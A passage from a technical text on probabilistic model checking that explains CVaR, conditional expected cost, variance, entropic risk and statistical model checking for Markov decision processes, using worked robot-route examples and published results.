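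The safe route's CVaR is 10 and the risky route's is 22, so 23.33 looks too cautious. It is exact, however, because a robot that chooses at random can reach it. Suppose it takes the safe route with probability 1/9 and the risky route otherwise. Its cost is 4 with probability 0.8, 10 with probability 1/9 and 40 with probability 4/45. The last two probabilities add up to exactly 0.2, so the CVaR is

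(10 × 1/9 + 40 × 4/45) / 0.2 = 23.33.

On the risky route alone, half of the worst fifth of trips are on a clear road and cost only 4. The random choice replaces these trips in the tail with trips that cost 10, and the share of blocked roads falls only from 0.1 to 0.089.

The weight of 1/9 follows from the table's formulas. Near b = 20/3, raising the threshold by 1 lowers the safe route's number by 4 and raises the risky route's by 0.5. These effects cancel when the safe route has weight 1/9 and the risky route 8/9, so no other threshold gives this policy a lower number. In general, either a deterministic policy or a random choice between two of them reaches the lowest bound.

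Randomised policies therefore matter for a CVaR limit, though not for a limit on expected cost. A CVaR limit of 23 would pass a check of deterministic policies alone, but the randomised policy above violates it. If the installed controller is known to be deterministic, 22 is the relevant maximum for the robot, and the encoding cannot prove it. But a fleet of deterministic robots can produce the same mixture. If one robot in nine always takes the safe route and the others always take the risky one, the cost of a randomly chosen trip has exactly the distribution above.

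### When the lowest bound is exact

The bound h(b) is valid even when it is not exact. It is exact only if minimizing over thresholds and maximizing over policies gives the same result in either order. The worst policy's CVaR is calculated using the best threshold for each policy, while h(b) uses one threshold for all policies. With only the two pure routes, the separate thresholds 10 and 4 give a maximum of 22, and the best common threshold gives 23.33. Including mixtures of the routes closes this gap.

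Xia and Glynn use von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that the order doesn't matter for the long-run cost per step. The theorem applies because the expression is linear in the policy's probabilities and convex in the threshold, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve.

The same argument works for accumulated cost if the largest expected cost M is finite. When a policy mixes other policies, its expected excess is linear in the mixing probabilities. No policy's VaR is higher than M / (1 − α), so the search for b can stop at that value, which is 50 for the robot. If M is infinite, as it is when the robot may wait at the start forever, the largest expected excess is also infinite for every threshold, and the encoding correctly proves no limit.

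Convexity also makes the search for b easy. Each policy's expression is a convex function of b, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. A search that moves b in whichever direction lowers the bound therefore ends at the lowest bound. If b is restricted to whole numbers, the result is at most one cost unit too high, because rounding b up raises the first term by less than 1 and cannot increase the excess.

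The neighbouring values can narrow this further. For the robot, thresholds of 5, 6, 7 and 8 give bounds of 30, 26, 23.5 and 24. Between 6 and 7, a convex curve must lie on or above both the line through the first two points and the line through the last two. These lines cross at 23.33, so the highest CVaR is between 23.33 and 23.5. Finding this range doesn't require testing any fractional thresholds.

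### Finding the policy with the least CVaR

An existential query uses the smallest expected excess, with `min` in place of `max`. One suitable threshold is again enough for a yes. At b = 10, the smallest expected excess is 0, on the safe route, so some policy has a CVaR of at most 10. The order of minimizing over policies and thresholds never affects the result, so this check is exact without a minimax theorem.

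The search is harder because the minimum of several convex curves need not be convex. In the table, the lower of the two routes' numbers falls from 38 to 22 at b = 4, rises to 23.33 at b = 20/3, and falls again to 10 at b = 10. A search that starts at b = 0 and stops when the number rises would return 22 and choose the risky route.

Xia and Glynn ran into the same problem with the long-run cost per step. Their algorithm sets b to the current policy's VaR, improves the policy for that threshold and repeats. In a portfolio model with 60 states, it usually converged within two or three rounds, but it ended at a CVaR of 4.43 or 12.58 depending on the starting policy. The robot would get stuck in the same way if it started with the risky route, because b would then be 4, and at that threshold the safe route scores 34, which is worse than the risky route's 22.

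In finance, the joint search over portfolios and thresholds is convex, as Rockafellar and Uryasev show, because an investor can divide the money. If a robot could similarly combine half a safe trip with half a risky trip, the cost would be 7 or 25, and the CVaR at level 0.8 would be 16, the average of the two trips' CVaRs of 10 and 22. But a robot can only choose randomly between whole trips, and choosing each with probability 0.5 gives a CVaR of 17.5, because this changes the probabilities of the costs but not the costs themselves. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise describes the formula as a linear program only for fixed probabilities. When a policy determines the probabilities, the program multiplies them by the threshold, and Xia and Glynn note that the result is no longer convex.

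A checker can still find the least CVaR by trying every threshold b. If all costs are whole numbers, the best policy's VaR is also a whole number, so the checker only needs to try whole-number thresholds. It can stop where Meggendorfer's algorithms stop, which for the robot is after b = 10. The run with many starting values covers all 11 thresholds, from 0 to 10, at once.

For each threshold, the best policy is deterministic and needs to remember only the state and the counter. This confirms Meggendorfer's conjecture about random choices for models where the expected costs are finite. Some models do require the counter. Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on a small MDP in which provably no policy that ignores the past is optimal.

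### Large costs and fine units

The main obstacle is the size of the counter. If costs are in cents and the useful thresholds are around 5,000 euros, the counter has about 500,000 values, and a model with 10,000 states can grow to as many as five billion states. Rounding every cost up to a whole euro, as for quantiles, reduces this maximum to about 50 million. The bound remains valid but is looser.

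A dedicated implementation could save memory because the counter never decreases. Once the counter reaches b, the enlarged model behaves like the original model with its ordinary costs. The implementation could solve that part first and then work down through the lower counter values, as the quantile algorithms do with budgets.

There seem to be no published running times for the encoding, so the size of model it can handle has to be estimated. The enlarged model is an ordinary MDP, and sound methods have computed reachability probabilities for MDPs with up to 100 million states. If expected costs converge as quickly, the encoding could handle an original model with 100,000 states and a threshold of about 1,000.

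## Severity given an accident, variance and exponential utility

CVaR averages cost over the worst runs, which make up a fixed share of all runs, whatever happens in them. An accident investigator usually starts from a specific event instead, and asks how likely an injury is once two vehicles have collided, or how much a failure costs when it happens. Besides these conditional quantities, alternatives to CVaR include the variance, which measures how widely costs scatter around their mean, and entropic risk, which gives high costs exponentially more weight.

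### Probability and cost given an event

The conditional probability of G given E is

P(G | E) = P(G and E) / P(E),

and it is undefined if E never happens. The conditional expected cost is the average cost over the runs in which E happens.

The expected cost given that the robot meets the blocked road is 40 under every policy that ever takes the risky route. If the robot always takes that route, the CVaR at level 0.9 is also 40, but only because trips that meet the blocked road make up exactly the worst tenth. If the robot chooses between the routes by a fair coin toss, the CVaR falls to 25 and the conditional cost stays at 40. If the road were blocked only one time in a hundred, always taking the risky route would give a CVaR of 7.6, and the conditional cost would still be 40.

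A limit on severity therefore doesn't restrict how often accidents happen, and extra minor accidents can help meet it. Suppose a new controller still meets the blocked road on 10% of trips but also scrapes a wall on another 30%, at a cost of 5. The average cost of an accident falls from 40 to (0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.4 = 13.75, although the robot now has four times as many accidents. A specification that limits severity needs a separate limit on the probability of an accident.

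Conditional queries are useful for testing how a system copes with failures too rare to affect its averages. *Trade-off Analysis Meets Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Baier, Dubslaff and Klüppelholz, gives the example of a system that must reach its goal with probability above 0.8 given that a failure occurs, even under the worst policy.

In Storm's query language, two vertical bars stand for "given":

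```
Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" || F "RavenOneAway" ]
```

For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that the players' best chance of winning is 0.3198, given that the raven at some point comes within one step of the orchard. Without that condition, it is 0.6314.

### Conditioning a Markov chain

If the policy is fixed, two ordinary queries and a division are enough. But dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If a collision has probability 10⁻⁶, an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ in either query makes the quotient useless, so both queries need a small relative error.

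Baier and colleagues also describe a way to build the condition into the chain. Before the event E has happened, the new probability of moving from state s to state t is

P(s, t) · P(E from t) / P(E from s).

Suppose a robot has to pass two crossings, collides with probability 0.1 at each one it reaches, and stops if it collides. The probability of a collision is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In the chain conditioned on a collision, the robot collides at the first crossing with probability 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.526, and otherwise is certain to collide at the second. If a collision has severity 40 at the first crossing and 20 at the second, the expected severity given a collision is 0.526 × 40 + 0.474 × 20 = 30.5. The user can also run any other query on the conditioned chain, including a quantile query.

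### Conditional probabilities in an MDP

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take the motorway or the city streets:

| | Motorway | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a collision with an injury | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Probability of an injury given a collision | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The highest conditional probability in the table is 0.4, on the motorway. A checker can't find it by optimising the injury and collision probabilities separately. Dividing the highest injury probability by the highest collision probability gives 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, and dividing it by the lowest gives 1. A designer also shouldn't minimise the conditional probability alone, because that would send the vehicle through the city, where it injures somebody two and a half times as often as on the motorway.

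The standard solution is the reset construction, which modifies the model so that a run that can no longer meet the condition returns to the start and doesn't count. On the motorway, 98% of trips end without a collision and start again, so the probability x of eventually causing an injury satisfies x = 0.008 + 0.98x, which gives x = 0.4. In the city, x = 0.02 + 0.9x gives x = 0.2. An ordinary reachability query on the modified model therefore returns the correct maximum of 0.4, and the method takes polynomial time. Baier and colleagues had a prototype based on PRISM by 2014.

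The resets add loops, and value iteration gets slower as the condition gets rarer. If a collision had probability 10⁻⁶ and led to an injury in 40% of cases, value iteration could stop early and estimate the probability of injury given a collision as 0.0000004, a million times too low. Such rare conditions are typical in safety queries because the condition is usually an accident.

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the loops. To find out whether the highest conditional probability is at least λ, they ask whether some policy that can meet the condition achieves

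P(G and E) − λ · P(E) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is an expected reward, so the checker can maximise it with standard methods. The method then searches for the right λ by bisection:

1. At λ = 0.5, the motorway scores 0.008 − 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.002 and the city −0.03. Both are negative, so the answer is below 0.5.
2. At λ = 0.25, the motorway scores 0.003 and the city −0.005. The answer is at least 0.25.
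3. The motorway was best both times. Each policy's score is a straight line in λ, so the motorway is also best everywhere in between, and the answer is 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.4.

Without the shortcut in the third step, bisection needs at most twenty rounds for a precision of 10⁻⁶. A policy that never meets the condition, such as keeping the vehicle in the garage, scores 0 for every λ and would make every threshold look achievable. The method therefore first removes the part of the model in which a policy can avoid the condition forever, and makes the policy choose a way out of it.

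In tests on 318 benchmarks, the reset method with ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong results on 171, meaning a relative error above one in a thousand. The new method's floating-point results were always correct. In exact arithmetic, the reset method exceeded the ten-minute limit on 60 benchmarks, plain bisection on 106, and bisection with the shortcut on 9. These gains matter for runtime monitors, which repeatedly compute the probability of imminent danger given what they have observed. For one airport model, the average time to evaluate a record of 250 steps fell from 21.7 to 0.42 seconds.

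The floating-point results were accurate, but they were not sound because Storm computed them with ordinary value iteration. Češka and colleagues observed that optimistic value iteration timed out on benchmarks where ordinary value iteration gave wrong results. A user who needs a guarantee can run the bisection in exact arithmetic and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Storm has included these algorithms for conditional probabilities since version 1.13.0.

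### Why conditional expected cost is harder

Replacing the probability of an injury with an expected cost makes the problem much harder. Baier, Klein and colleagues explain this with a small model in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017). Half the runs incur a cost of r and reach the goal. The other half reach a junction, where the policy can either go to the goal at no cost or take a detour. Each detour costs 1 and, with probability 0.5, ends the run short of the goal. Otherwise it leads back to the junction.

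What is the highest expected cost, given that the run arrives? If the policy makes n detours before going to the goal, the answer is

r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1).

The best number of detours is r + 2, so the policy must count them. This number depends on r, a cost on a branch that the run can no longer reach, so the checker can't work out the best action at the junction only from what can happen after it. If runs started at the junction, the conditional expected cost would have no upper limit, because n detours give a value of n.

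Baier and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether the maximum is finite. Deciding whether it exceeds a threshold is PSPACE-hard, and their algorithm takes exponential time. In a Markov chain, the calculation takes polynomial time. They also tested a research prototype.

The difficulty comes from costs that a run incurs before it is clear whether the event will happen. A limit on severity often needs only the costs from the accident onwards, and an ordinary query can bound those. The following PRISM query finds the highest expected remaining cost in any accident state:

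```
filter(max, R{"cost"}max=? [ F "goal" ], "bad")
```

For the robot it returns 40. The average cost after an accident can't exceed 40 under any policy, because this average is weighted over the accident states. The bound can be too high if no policy always ends up in the worst accident state, but it is valid whenever the method for computing the expected cost is sound.

### Penalising the variance

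The variance of the cost is

Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − E[X]².

The variance of X is 0 on the safe route. On the risky route, E[X²] = 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 1,600 = 174.4, so the variance is 174.4 − 7.6² = 116.64.

In a Markov chain, a checker needs two rounds of linear equations and no cost counter. It first computes the expected remaining cost e(s) of every state. If a step costs w and the remaining cost after it is Y, then (w + Y)² = w² + 2wY + Y². The expected square m(s) of the remaining cost therefore satisfies

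m(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s, s′) · [ w² + 2w · e(s′) + m(s′) ].

The usual way to combine mean and variance is to minimise E[X] + λ · Var(X), where a larger λ means more caution. The idea comes from finance. Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that portfolios be judged by the mean and variance of their returns. For the robot, the safe route scores 10 and the risky route scores 7.6 + 116.64λ, so the safe route is better when λ is above about 0.021.

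The variance penalty also applies to costs below the mean. Suppose an engineer improves the risky route so that a clear road costs 0 instead of 4. No trip costs more than before, and the mean falls from 7.6 to 4, but the variance rises to 0.09 × 40² = 144. At λ = 0.2, the penalised cost rises from 30.9 to 32.8, so it violates monotonicity, the first of the coherence conditions.

A controller can exploit this flaw by wasting resources. Suppose the safe route is closed, λ is 0.2, and the robot may drive in circles after finding the road clear. Each unit it wastes raises the mean but narrows the gap between trips that use few resources and trips that use many. The best policy under this score wastes 11 units whenever the road is clear, which raises the mean to 17.5 and improves the score from 30.9 to 28.75.

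*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) studies the opposite case, in which a policy collects rewards and maximises their mean minus λ times their variance. It proves that once a run has collected more than a certain amount, an optimal policy minimises what it still collects, because further reward would add more to the variance penalty than to the mean. Below that amount, the policy has to remember how much it has collected, which again requires a counter.

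The best policy never needs to choose at random, because a mixture of policies has a mean equal to the average of their means, but a variance at least as large as the average of their variances. The robot's two routes have variances of 0 and 116.64, which average 58.32, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a variance of 59.76.

The known algorithm for computing the optimum takes exponential space. Deciding whether the optimum reaches a threshold is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time method. But Piribauer and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a policy with the least variance among those with the best possible mean. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness. A designer can use the algorithm to break ties between policies with the same average performance.

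### Other ways to measure deviation

An obvious repair is to count only the bad deviations. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, examine this and several other penalties, again for rewards. Translated into costs, their measures take these values for the risky route before and after the improvement:

| | Clear road costs 4 | Clear road costs 0 |
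|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 7.6 | 4 |
| Variance | 116.64 | 144 |
| Semi-variance (counts only costs above the mean) | 104.98 | 129.6 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 6.48 | 7.2 |
| Expected excess over a fixed threshold of 10 | 3 | 3 |

The semi-variance ignores trips below the mean, but it rises too, because the improvement lowers the mean and leaves the blocked road, at 40, further above it. Baier and colleagues prove that for every λ there are models in which optimal policies for the semi-variance must minimise further rewards. These policies may also need to randomise, which makes the semi-variance less convenient than the variance it was meant to replace.

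The mean absolute deviation, E[|X − E[X]|], grows linearly with the distance from the mean, and it avoids the problem if λ is at most 1/2. If the value of X in an outcome with probability p falls by a small amount d, the mean falls by pd. Values above the mean are then pd further from it, which raises the mean absolute deviation by less than 2pd. With λ at most 1/2, the penalty therefore rises by less than pd, so it can't outweigh the fall in the mean. Baier and colleagues prove that the limit of 1/2 is tight, so larger values of λ bring the problem back in some models.

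However, the computation is harder. The algorithm solves a quadratic program of exponential size, and optimal policies need both memory and randomness. Even in a Markov chain without loops, comparing the mean absolute deviation with a threshold is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of all assignments to its variables. Computing the variance of a Markov chain takes only polynomial time.

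The most practical penalty in the table replaces the mean with a fixed threshold t that the designer chooses. The policy minimises E[X] + λ · E[max(X − t, 0)]. Reducing X in outcomes where it is already low never worsens this score, because t is fixed. For t = 10, the risky route scores 7.6 + 3λ, so the safe route is better when λ is above 0.8. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, and the method takes pseudo-polynomial time.

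Baier and colleagues tested their algorithms for the mean absolute deviation and the fixed threshold in a few experiments. For costs, a user can also compute the threshold version in PRISM with the encoding from the previous section, by charging each action its ordinary cost plus λ times its excess over t. This is the only deviation penalty here that a specification writer can optimise with a released tool and a guarantee.

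### Exponential utility

The entropic risk of a cost X with parameter β > 0 is

ERM_β(X) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)].

The exponential gives high-cost runs more weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into a cost. For the risky route at β = 0.1, the expectation is 0.9 · e^0.4 + 0.1 · e^4 = 6.80, and the entropic risk is 10 · ln 6.80 = 19.17. The safe route has an entropic risk of 10 at every β.

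| β | Entropic risk of the risky route |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 8.24 |
| 0.03 | 9.92 |
| 0.1 | 19.17 |
| 1 | 37.70 |
| very large | 40 |

The entropic risk rises from the mean toward the highest possible cost as β grows, and the robot switches to the safe route at a β of about 0.031. If X is normally distributed, the entropic risk is exactly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. For the risky route at β = 0.01, this formula gives 8.18, close to the correct 8.24. At β = 0.1 it gives 13.4, which is much too low because the robot's costs are far from normally distributed.

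Unlike the variance penalty, entropic risk never rises when costs fall. When the clear road becomes free, the value at β = 0.1 falls from 19.17 to 18.50. But entropic risk isn't coherent, because it depends on the unit of cost. Doubling every cost on the risky route almost triples the value at β = 0.1, from 19.17 to 57.04. Anyone who changes the unit from euros to cents must also divide β by 100. The value is also hard to explain to an inspector, who can check a claim such as "a cost above 20 in at most 5% of trips" but has little basis for choosing β.

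### Why entropic risk needs no cost counter

The advantage of the exponential is that it turns sums into products. If a run has already cost c and the remaining cost is Y, then exp(β(c + Y)) = exp(βc) · exp(βY). The past appears only as a factor that is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. Let u(s) be the lowest expected value of exp(β · remaining cost) from state s. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

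u(s) = min over actions α of [ exp(β · cost(s, α)) · Σ_{s′} P(s, α, s′) · u(s′) ].

At β = 0.1, u is 1.49 for the clear road and 54.60 for the blocked road. At the start, u is e ≈ 2.72 for the safe route and 6.80 for the risky route. The minimum is e, which converts back to 10 · ln e = 10, the cost of the safe route.

The calculation needs one number per state. It also avoids the conflict between nested and whole-run values that affects CVaR, because a nested entropic risk equals the entropic risk of the total. Two independent trips on the risky route have a value of 2 × 19.17 = 38.3 under both calculations. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) notes that for discounted costs, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the step number. The step number matters because discounting shrinks later costs,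 which has the same effect as a smaller β.

The state-by-state calculation works only if the objective is a sum of costs. Santos and colleagues study objectives that depend on how often each state occurs, such as exploring three rooms as evenly as possible when the passage to one of them may wreck the robot. With a large β, the robot is cautious and stays in the two safe rooms. The best policy for such objectives generally depends on the whole history, and Santos and colleagues approximate it with a tree search that can reach any desired accuracy.

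### When the value is infinite

Loops can make the entropic risk infinite even if the expected cost is small. Suppose again that the robot tosses a coin at a cost of 1 per toss until it gets heads. The expected cost is 2. The cost is n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and its weight e^(βn) grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks if e^β is 2 or more. The entropic risk is therefore 3.09 at β = 0.5 but infinite from β = ln 2, or about 0.69. In the corridor with 19 doors on each side, where every departure from the dock costs 1, the entropic risk is infinite for any β above about two in a million. A user who ignores the slowest loop in the model when choosing β may get an infinite answer for every policy.

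For rewards, the formula becomes −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βR)], and low outcomes carry the most weight. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) compares a safe action that yields 6 with a risky action that yields either 2 or an infinite total, each with probability 0.5. The risky action has infinite expected reward, so an optimiser that maximises expected reward always chooses it. Its entropic value is 2 + ln 2 / β, which is finite because an infinite reward contributes exp(−∞) = 0. At β = 1 this value is 2.69, so the safe action is better. The risky action is better only when β is below about 0.17.

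The games in that paper have a second player, who chooses in some states and tries to minimize the value. The basic problem is to decide whether the first player has a strategy that keeps the value above a threshold against every strategy of the opponent. This is the natural model if part of the environment is hostile. The definition also allows a base other than e. With base 2 and whole-number rewards and parameters, all factors are fractions, so a checker could compare values exactly. Powers of e are irrational, so an exact engine can't store them as fractions.

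Neither PRISM nor Storm appears to offer a query for entropic risk. For rewards, a reachability query can replace it. The modeller lets every action with reward w stop the run with probability 1 − exp(−βw). A run with total reward R then reaches the goal with probability exp(−βR), so `Pmin` for reaching the goal equals the lowest value of E[exp(−βR)]. In the example at β = 1, the safe action gives 0.0025 and the risky action 0.068. The method works if every run either reaches the goal or keeps collecting rewards forever, and interval iteration makes the result sound. The error bound must be relative, because a relative error of 10⁻⁶ in the probability becomes an absolute error of about 10⁻⁶ / β in the entropic risk.

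The same trick doesn't work for costs, because the factors exp(βw) are above 1 and can't be probabilities. If the total cost has a known maximum, the user can instead track the cost so far in a counter c and give each action a cost of exp(β(c + w)) − exp(βc). The expected total is then E[exp(βX)] − 1, or 5.80 for the risky route at β = 0.1. The counter has to run up to the highest possible total cost, so this encoding loses the main advantage of entropic risk. A dedicated solver for the equation above would not need the counter.

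Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, also reweights outcomes. It treats losses differently from gains and overweights small probabilities of extreme outcomes. If a probability of 0.1 weighs as much as 0.17, the risky route has a subjective cost of 4 + 0.17 × 36 = 10.1, and a person would narrowly prefer the safe route. The weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all outcomes of the run, so, as with CVaR, a checker can't combine the values of successor states. PRISM and Storm don't appear to have a query for it. Because prospect theory describes human error, it is also a questionable basis for a safety limit, though it could help predict what a human operator in the model will do.

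### What changes if costs can be negative

Nearly all the algorithms for cost budgets, CVaR and conditional expected cost rely on the total cost never falling. Once the total passes a certain point, the best policy no longer depends on it, so a finite counter is enough. If the cost is energy used and a robot can regain energy, the total can fall back below any such point.

Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, linked these problems to an old question about number sequences. In a linear recurrence sequence, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. For example, starting with 1 and 1 and repeatedly subtracting the term before last from the last term gives 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and so on. The Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms of a given sequence are at least 0, and the Skolem problem is to decide whether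 any term equals 0. For this sequence, the answer to the first is no, because the fourth term is negative, and the answer to the second is yes, because the third term is 0.

A computer can find a negative term, if there is one, by checking the terms in order. If it finds none, nobody knows a general rule for when to stop. After decades of work, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve the Positivity problem or the Skolem problem for all sequences. A solution to the Positivity problem would also solve the Skolem problem. Even a solution limited to sequences in which each term depends on the previous six would bring a major breakthrough in number theory.

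Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, show how to turn any such sequence into an MDP with whole-number costs, some of them negative, so that comparing the MDP's optimal value with a threshold settles the Positivity problem. An algorithm for any of the following questions would therefore solve it too:

- whether the best probability of keeping the total cost within a budget exceeds a threshold, and what the corresponding quantile is;
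- whether the best CVaR of the accumulated cost exceeds a threshold;
- whether the best conditional expected cost exceeds a threshold;
- whether some policy keeps a battery from ever running empty with more than a given probability.

For costs that are never negative, the first three have exponential-time algorithms. The results explain why nobody has found an algorithm for the general versions, but they don't prove that those versions are unsolvable. Optimal policies can also need infinite memory in this setting, and optimal values can be irrational.

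The hardness depends on the policy's choices. In a Markov chain, which has no such choices, the conditional expected cost can be computed in polynomial time even if costs can be negative. The ordinary expected cost can also be computed in polynomial time with negative costs, even in an MDP. If the cost depends only on the final state, the modeller can add a constant to make every value non-negative and subtract it from the CVaR afterwards.

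A ratio can also introduce negative costs into a specification unnoticed. "The robot has never used more than 3 units of energy per delivery" means that energy minus 3 times the number of deliveries never rises above 0, and each delivery lowers that total. Baier, Dubslaff and Klüppelholz prove that limits on ratios and limits on totals that mix positive and negative costs are equally hard in general. In one of their Markov chains, a total rises by 1 with probability p and otherwise falls by 1. It has a positive chance of never falling below 0 only if p is above 0.5, so a graph search, which ignores the exact probabilities, can't decide even whether such a requirement has a positive chance of being met.

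These results don't apply to many real models, because their totals are bounded. For example, a battery that holds 100 units and changes by whole units has only 101 charge levels, so the model checker can treat charge as an ordinary state variable and "empty" as a state to check for. When totals are unbounded, algorithms can still approximate some of the quantities, including the probability that a counter ever drops below zero.

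## Models that are too large, uncertain or partly hidden

The algorithms in the previous sections need a complete list of states, or a compressed form of one, and an exact value for every probability. They also assume that the system's current state is known whenever a policy chooses an action. Many real systems violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

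Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and counts how often harm occurs. The simulator keeps only the current state in memory, so it can handle models with billions of states. The user has to fix a policy first, because a simulated run can't continue past an unresolved choice.

Statistical model checking produces a confidence interval. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. At 95% confidence, at most one interval in twenty may miss the true value on average. Interval iteration gives a stronger guarantee, because its bounds are always correct apart from rounding errors.

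The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, needs at most 9,701 runs to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. An older formula by Okamoto requires 18,445. It sets the number of runs at n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the error and δ is the probability of a wrong interval, so a tenth of the error takes a hundred times as many runs.

Very small probabilities are the main difficulty. If harm has probability p, the probability that n runs all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so n harmless runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A two-sided interval gives about 3.7/n. Showing that p is below one in a billion therefore requires about three billion harmless runs, which take 35 days on one processor at one millisecond per run. Interval iteration needed only 306 passes for the earlier machine with a failure probability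 of 10⁻⁸.

A safe system can also fail this test. If the true probability of harm is half the limit, there is a 0.78 probability that at least one of the three billion runs ends in harm. To allow for one harmful run, the engineer has to plan about 4.7 billion runs from the start. Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs by steering them towards failures and correcting for this in the estimate, but Budde and colleagues leave a sound treatment of it to future work.

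Slow loops are a problem for sampling too. In the corridor with 19 doors on each side, an average run takes about 1.6 million steps.

### Quantiles, means and CVaR from samples

Sampling can also bound the whole cost distribution. Let δ again be the permitted probability of error. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW), the observed share of runs that cost at most x differs from the true probability by at most

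Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

for all x at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use this to bound quantiles, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and entropic risk. A single confidence statement covers all of them.

Suppose the robot takes the risky route 10,000 times and meets the blocked road 1,000 times. At 95% confidence, Δ is 0.0136, so the probability of a cost of at most 4 is between 0.886 and 0.914. The value-at-risk (VaR) is 4 at level 0.8 and 40 at level 0.95, but it could be either at level 0.9. More runs won't settle this, because the true probability is exactly 0.9 and a valid interval around it includes values both above and below 0.9.

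These bounds on the VaR don't require a known maximum cost. Upper bounds on the mean and the CVaR do, because up to 1.36% of trips could have costs that the sample missed. The bounds therefore depend on how high those costs could be:

| Known maximum cost | Upper bound on the mean | Upper bound on the CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.1 | 24.4 |
| 400 | 13.0 | 48.9 |
| 4,000 | 61.9 | 293 |
| none | none | none |

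The true values are 7.6 and 22. The swamp from the CVaR section shows why the last row can't be improved. It has probability 10⁻⁶ and an average cost of 100 million, so it adds 100 to the mean, but there is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 trips includes it.

Costs are never negative, so sampling can put a lower bound on the expected cost even when the costs have no known maximum. It can therefore prove that a system exceeds a limit on expected cost, but it can't prove that the system stays within one unless a maximum is known. If every run ends after at most k steps and no step costs more than r, then k · r is such a maximum. For a finite Markov chain without a deadline, a step limit can in theory be derived from the number of states and the smallest transition probability, but it is far too high in practice. In one five-state example, Budde and colleagues would have to allow for runs of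 more than 500 million steps.

MODES, the simulator of the Modest Toolset, has supported the DKW bounds since version 3.1.287. Budde and colleagues tried them on a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states. From 1,000 runs, MODES computed a 0.3-quantile of 10 or 11 draws and a lower bound of 11.82 on the mean, but no upper bound on the mean. MODES treats outcomes as rewards, so its CVaR is the average of the lowest outcomes, which was between 7.28 and 9.21 here. Bounding that average requires a known minimum instead of a known maximum. To bound the average of the highest costs, a user can export the distribution with its confidence band and do the calculation in the table above.

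DKW is inefficient for extreme levels. At level 0.999, Δ must be at most 0.001, so DKW needs about 1.8 million runs to give any upper bound on the VaR. A simpler method needs only about 3,000 runs. With 95% confidence, the highest cost among them is at least the VaR, because it can be lower only if every run misses the worst thousandth of outcomes.

### Wrong intervals in existing tools

Budde and colleagues surveyed eleven statistical model checkers and found that many used unsound methods by default. When the user set the number of runs, five of the eight tools that offered this option used a sound method for probabilities, but only two of ten did when the user set the precision. In both cases, PRISM 4.8.1 used Student's t-distribution, which relies on averages being roughly normally distributed.

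This assumption fails when rare outcomes matter. Suppose a cost is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1. There is a 61% chance that the cost is 0 in all of 500 runs, in which case the usual formula gives a mean of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. In the experiment, only about 39% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true mean.

Another common mistake is to keep simulating until the interval is narrow enough. The estimate and the width of the interval come from the same runs, so a lucky series of harmless runs makes the estimate too low and also narrows the interval, which stops the simulation.

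Budde and colleagues measured the effect on 44 benchmarks with expected costs. They computed 5,000 intervals per benchmark, each with a claimed confidence of 95%:

| Method | Benchmarks with significantly too many wrong intervals | Lowest share of correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t-distribution | 9 | 90.2% |
| Stop when narrow enough | 16 | 72.3% |
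| DKW | 0 | 99.9% |

When the user sets the precision, the sound method is Hoeffding's inequality, which extends Okamoto's formula to costs. It is slow, exceeding the ten-minute limit on 39 of the 44 benchmarks. MODES now gives sound methods priority by default.

### Sampling policies

If the user doesn't fix a policy, many statistical tools choose among the available actions at random. For the robot, this gives a 0.05 probability of meeting the blocked road, which is half the maximum. Such a result can't support a claim about every policy.

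Lightweight strategy sampling simulates many policies without storing them. It identifies each policy by a 32-bit number. In every state, the simulator hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to select an action. The same number always leads to the same action in the same state, so each policy is deterministic.

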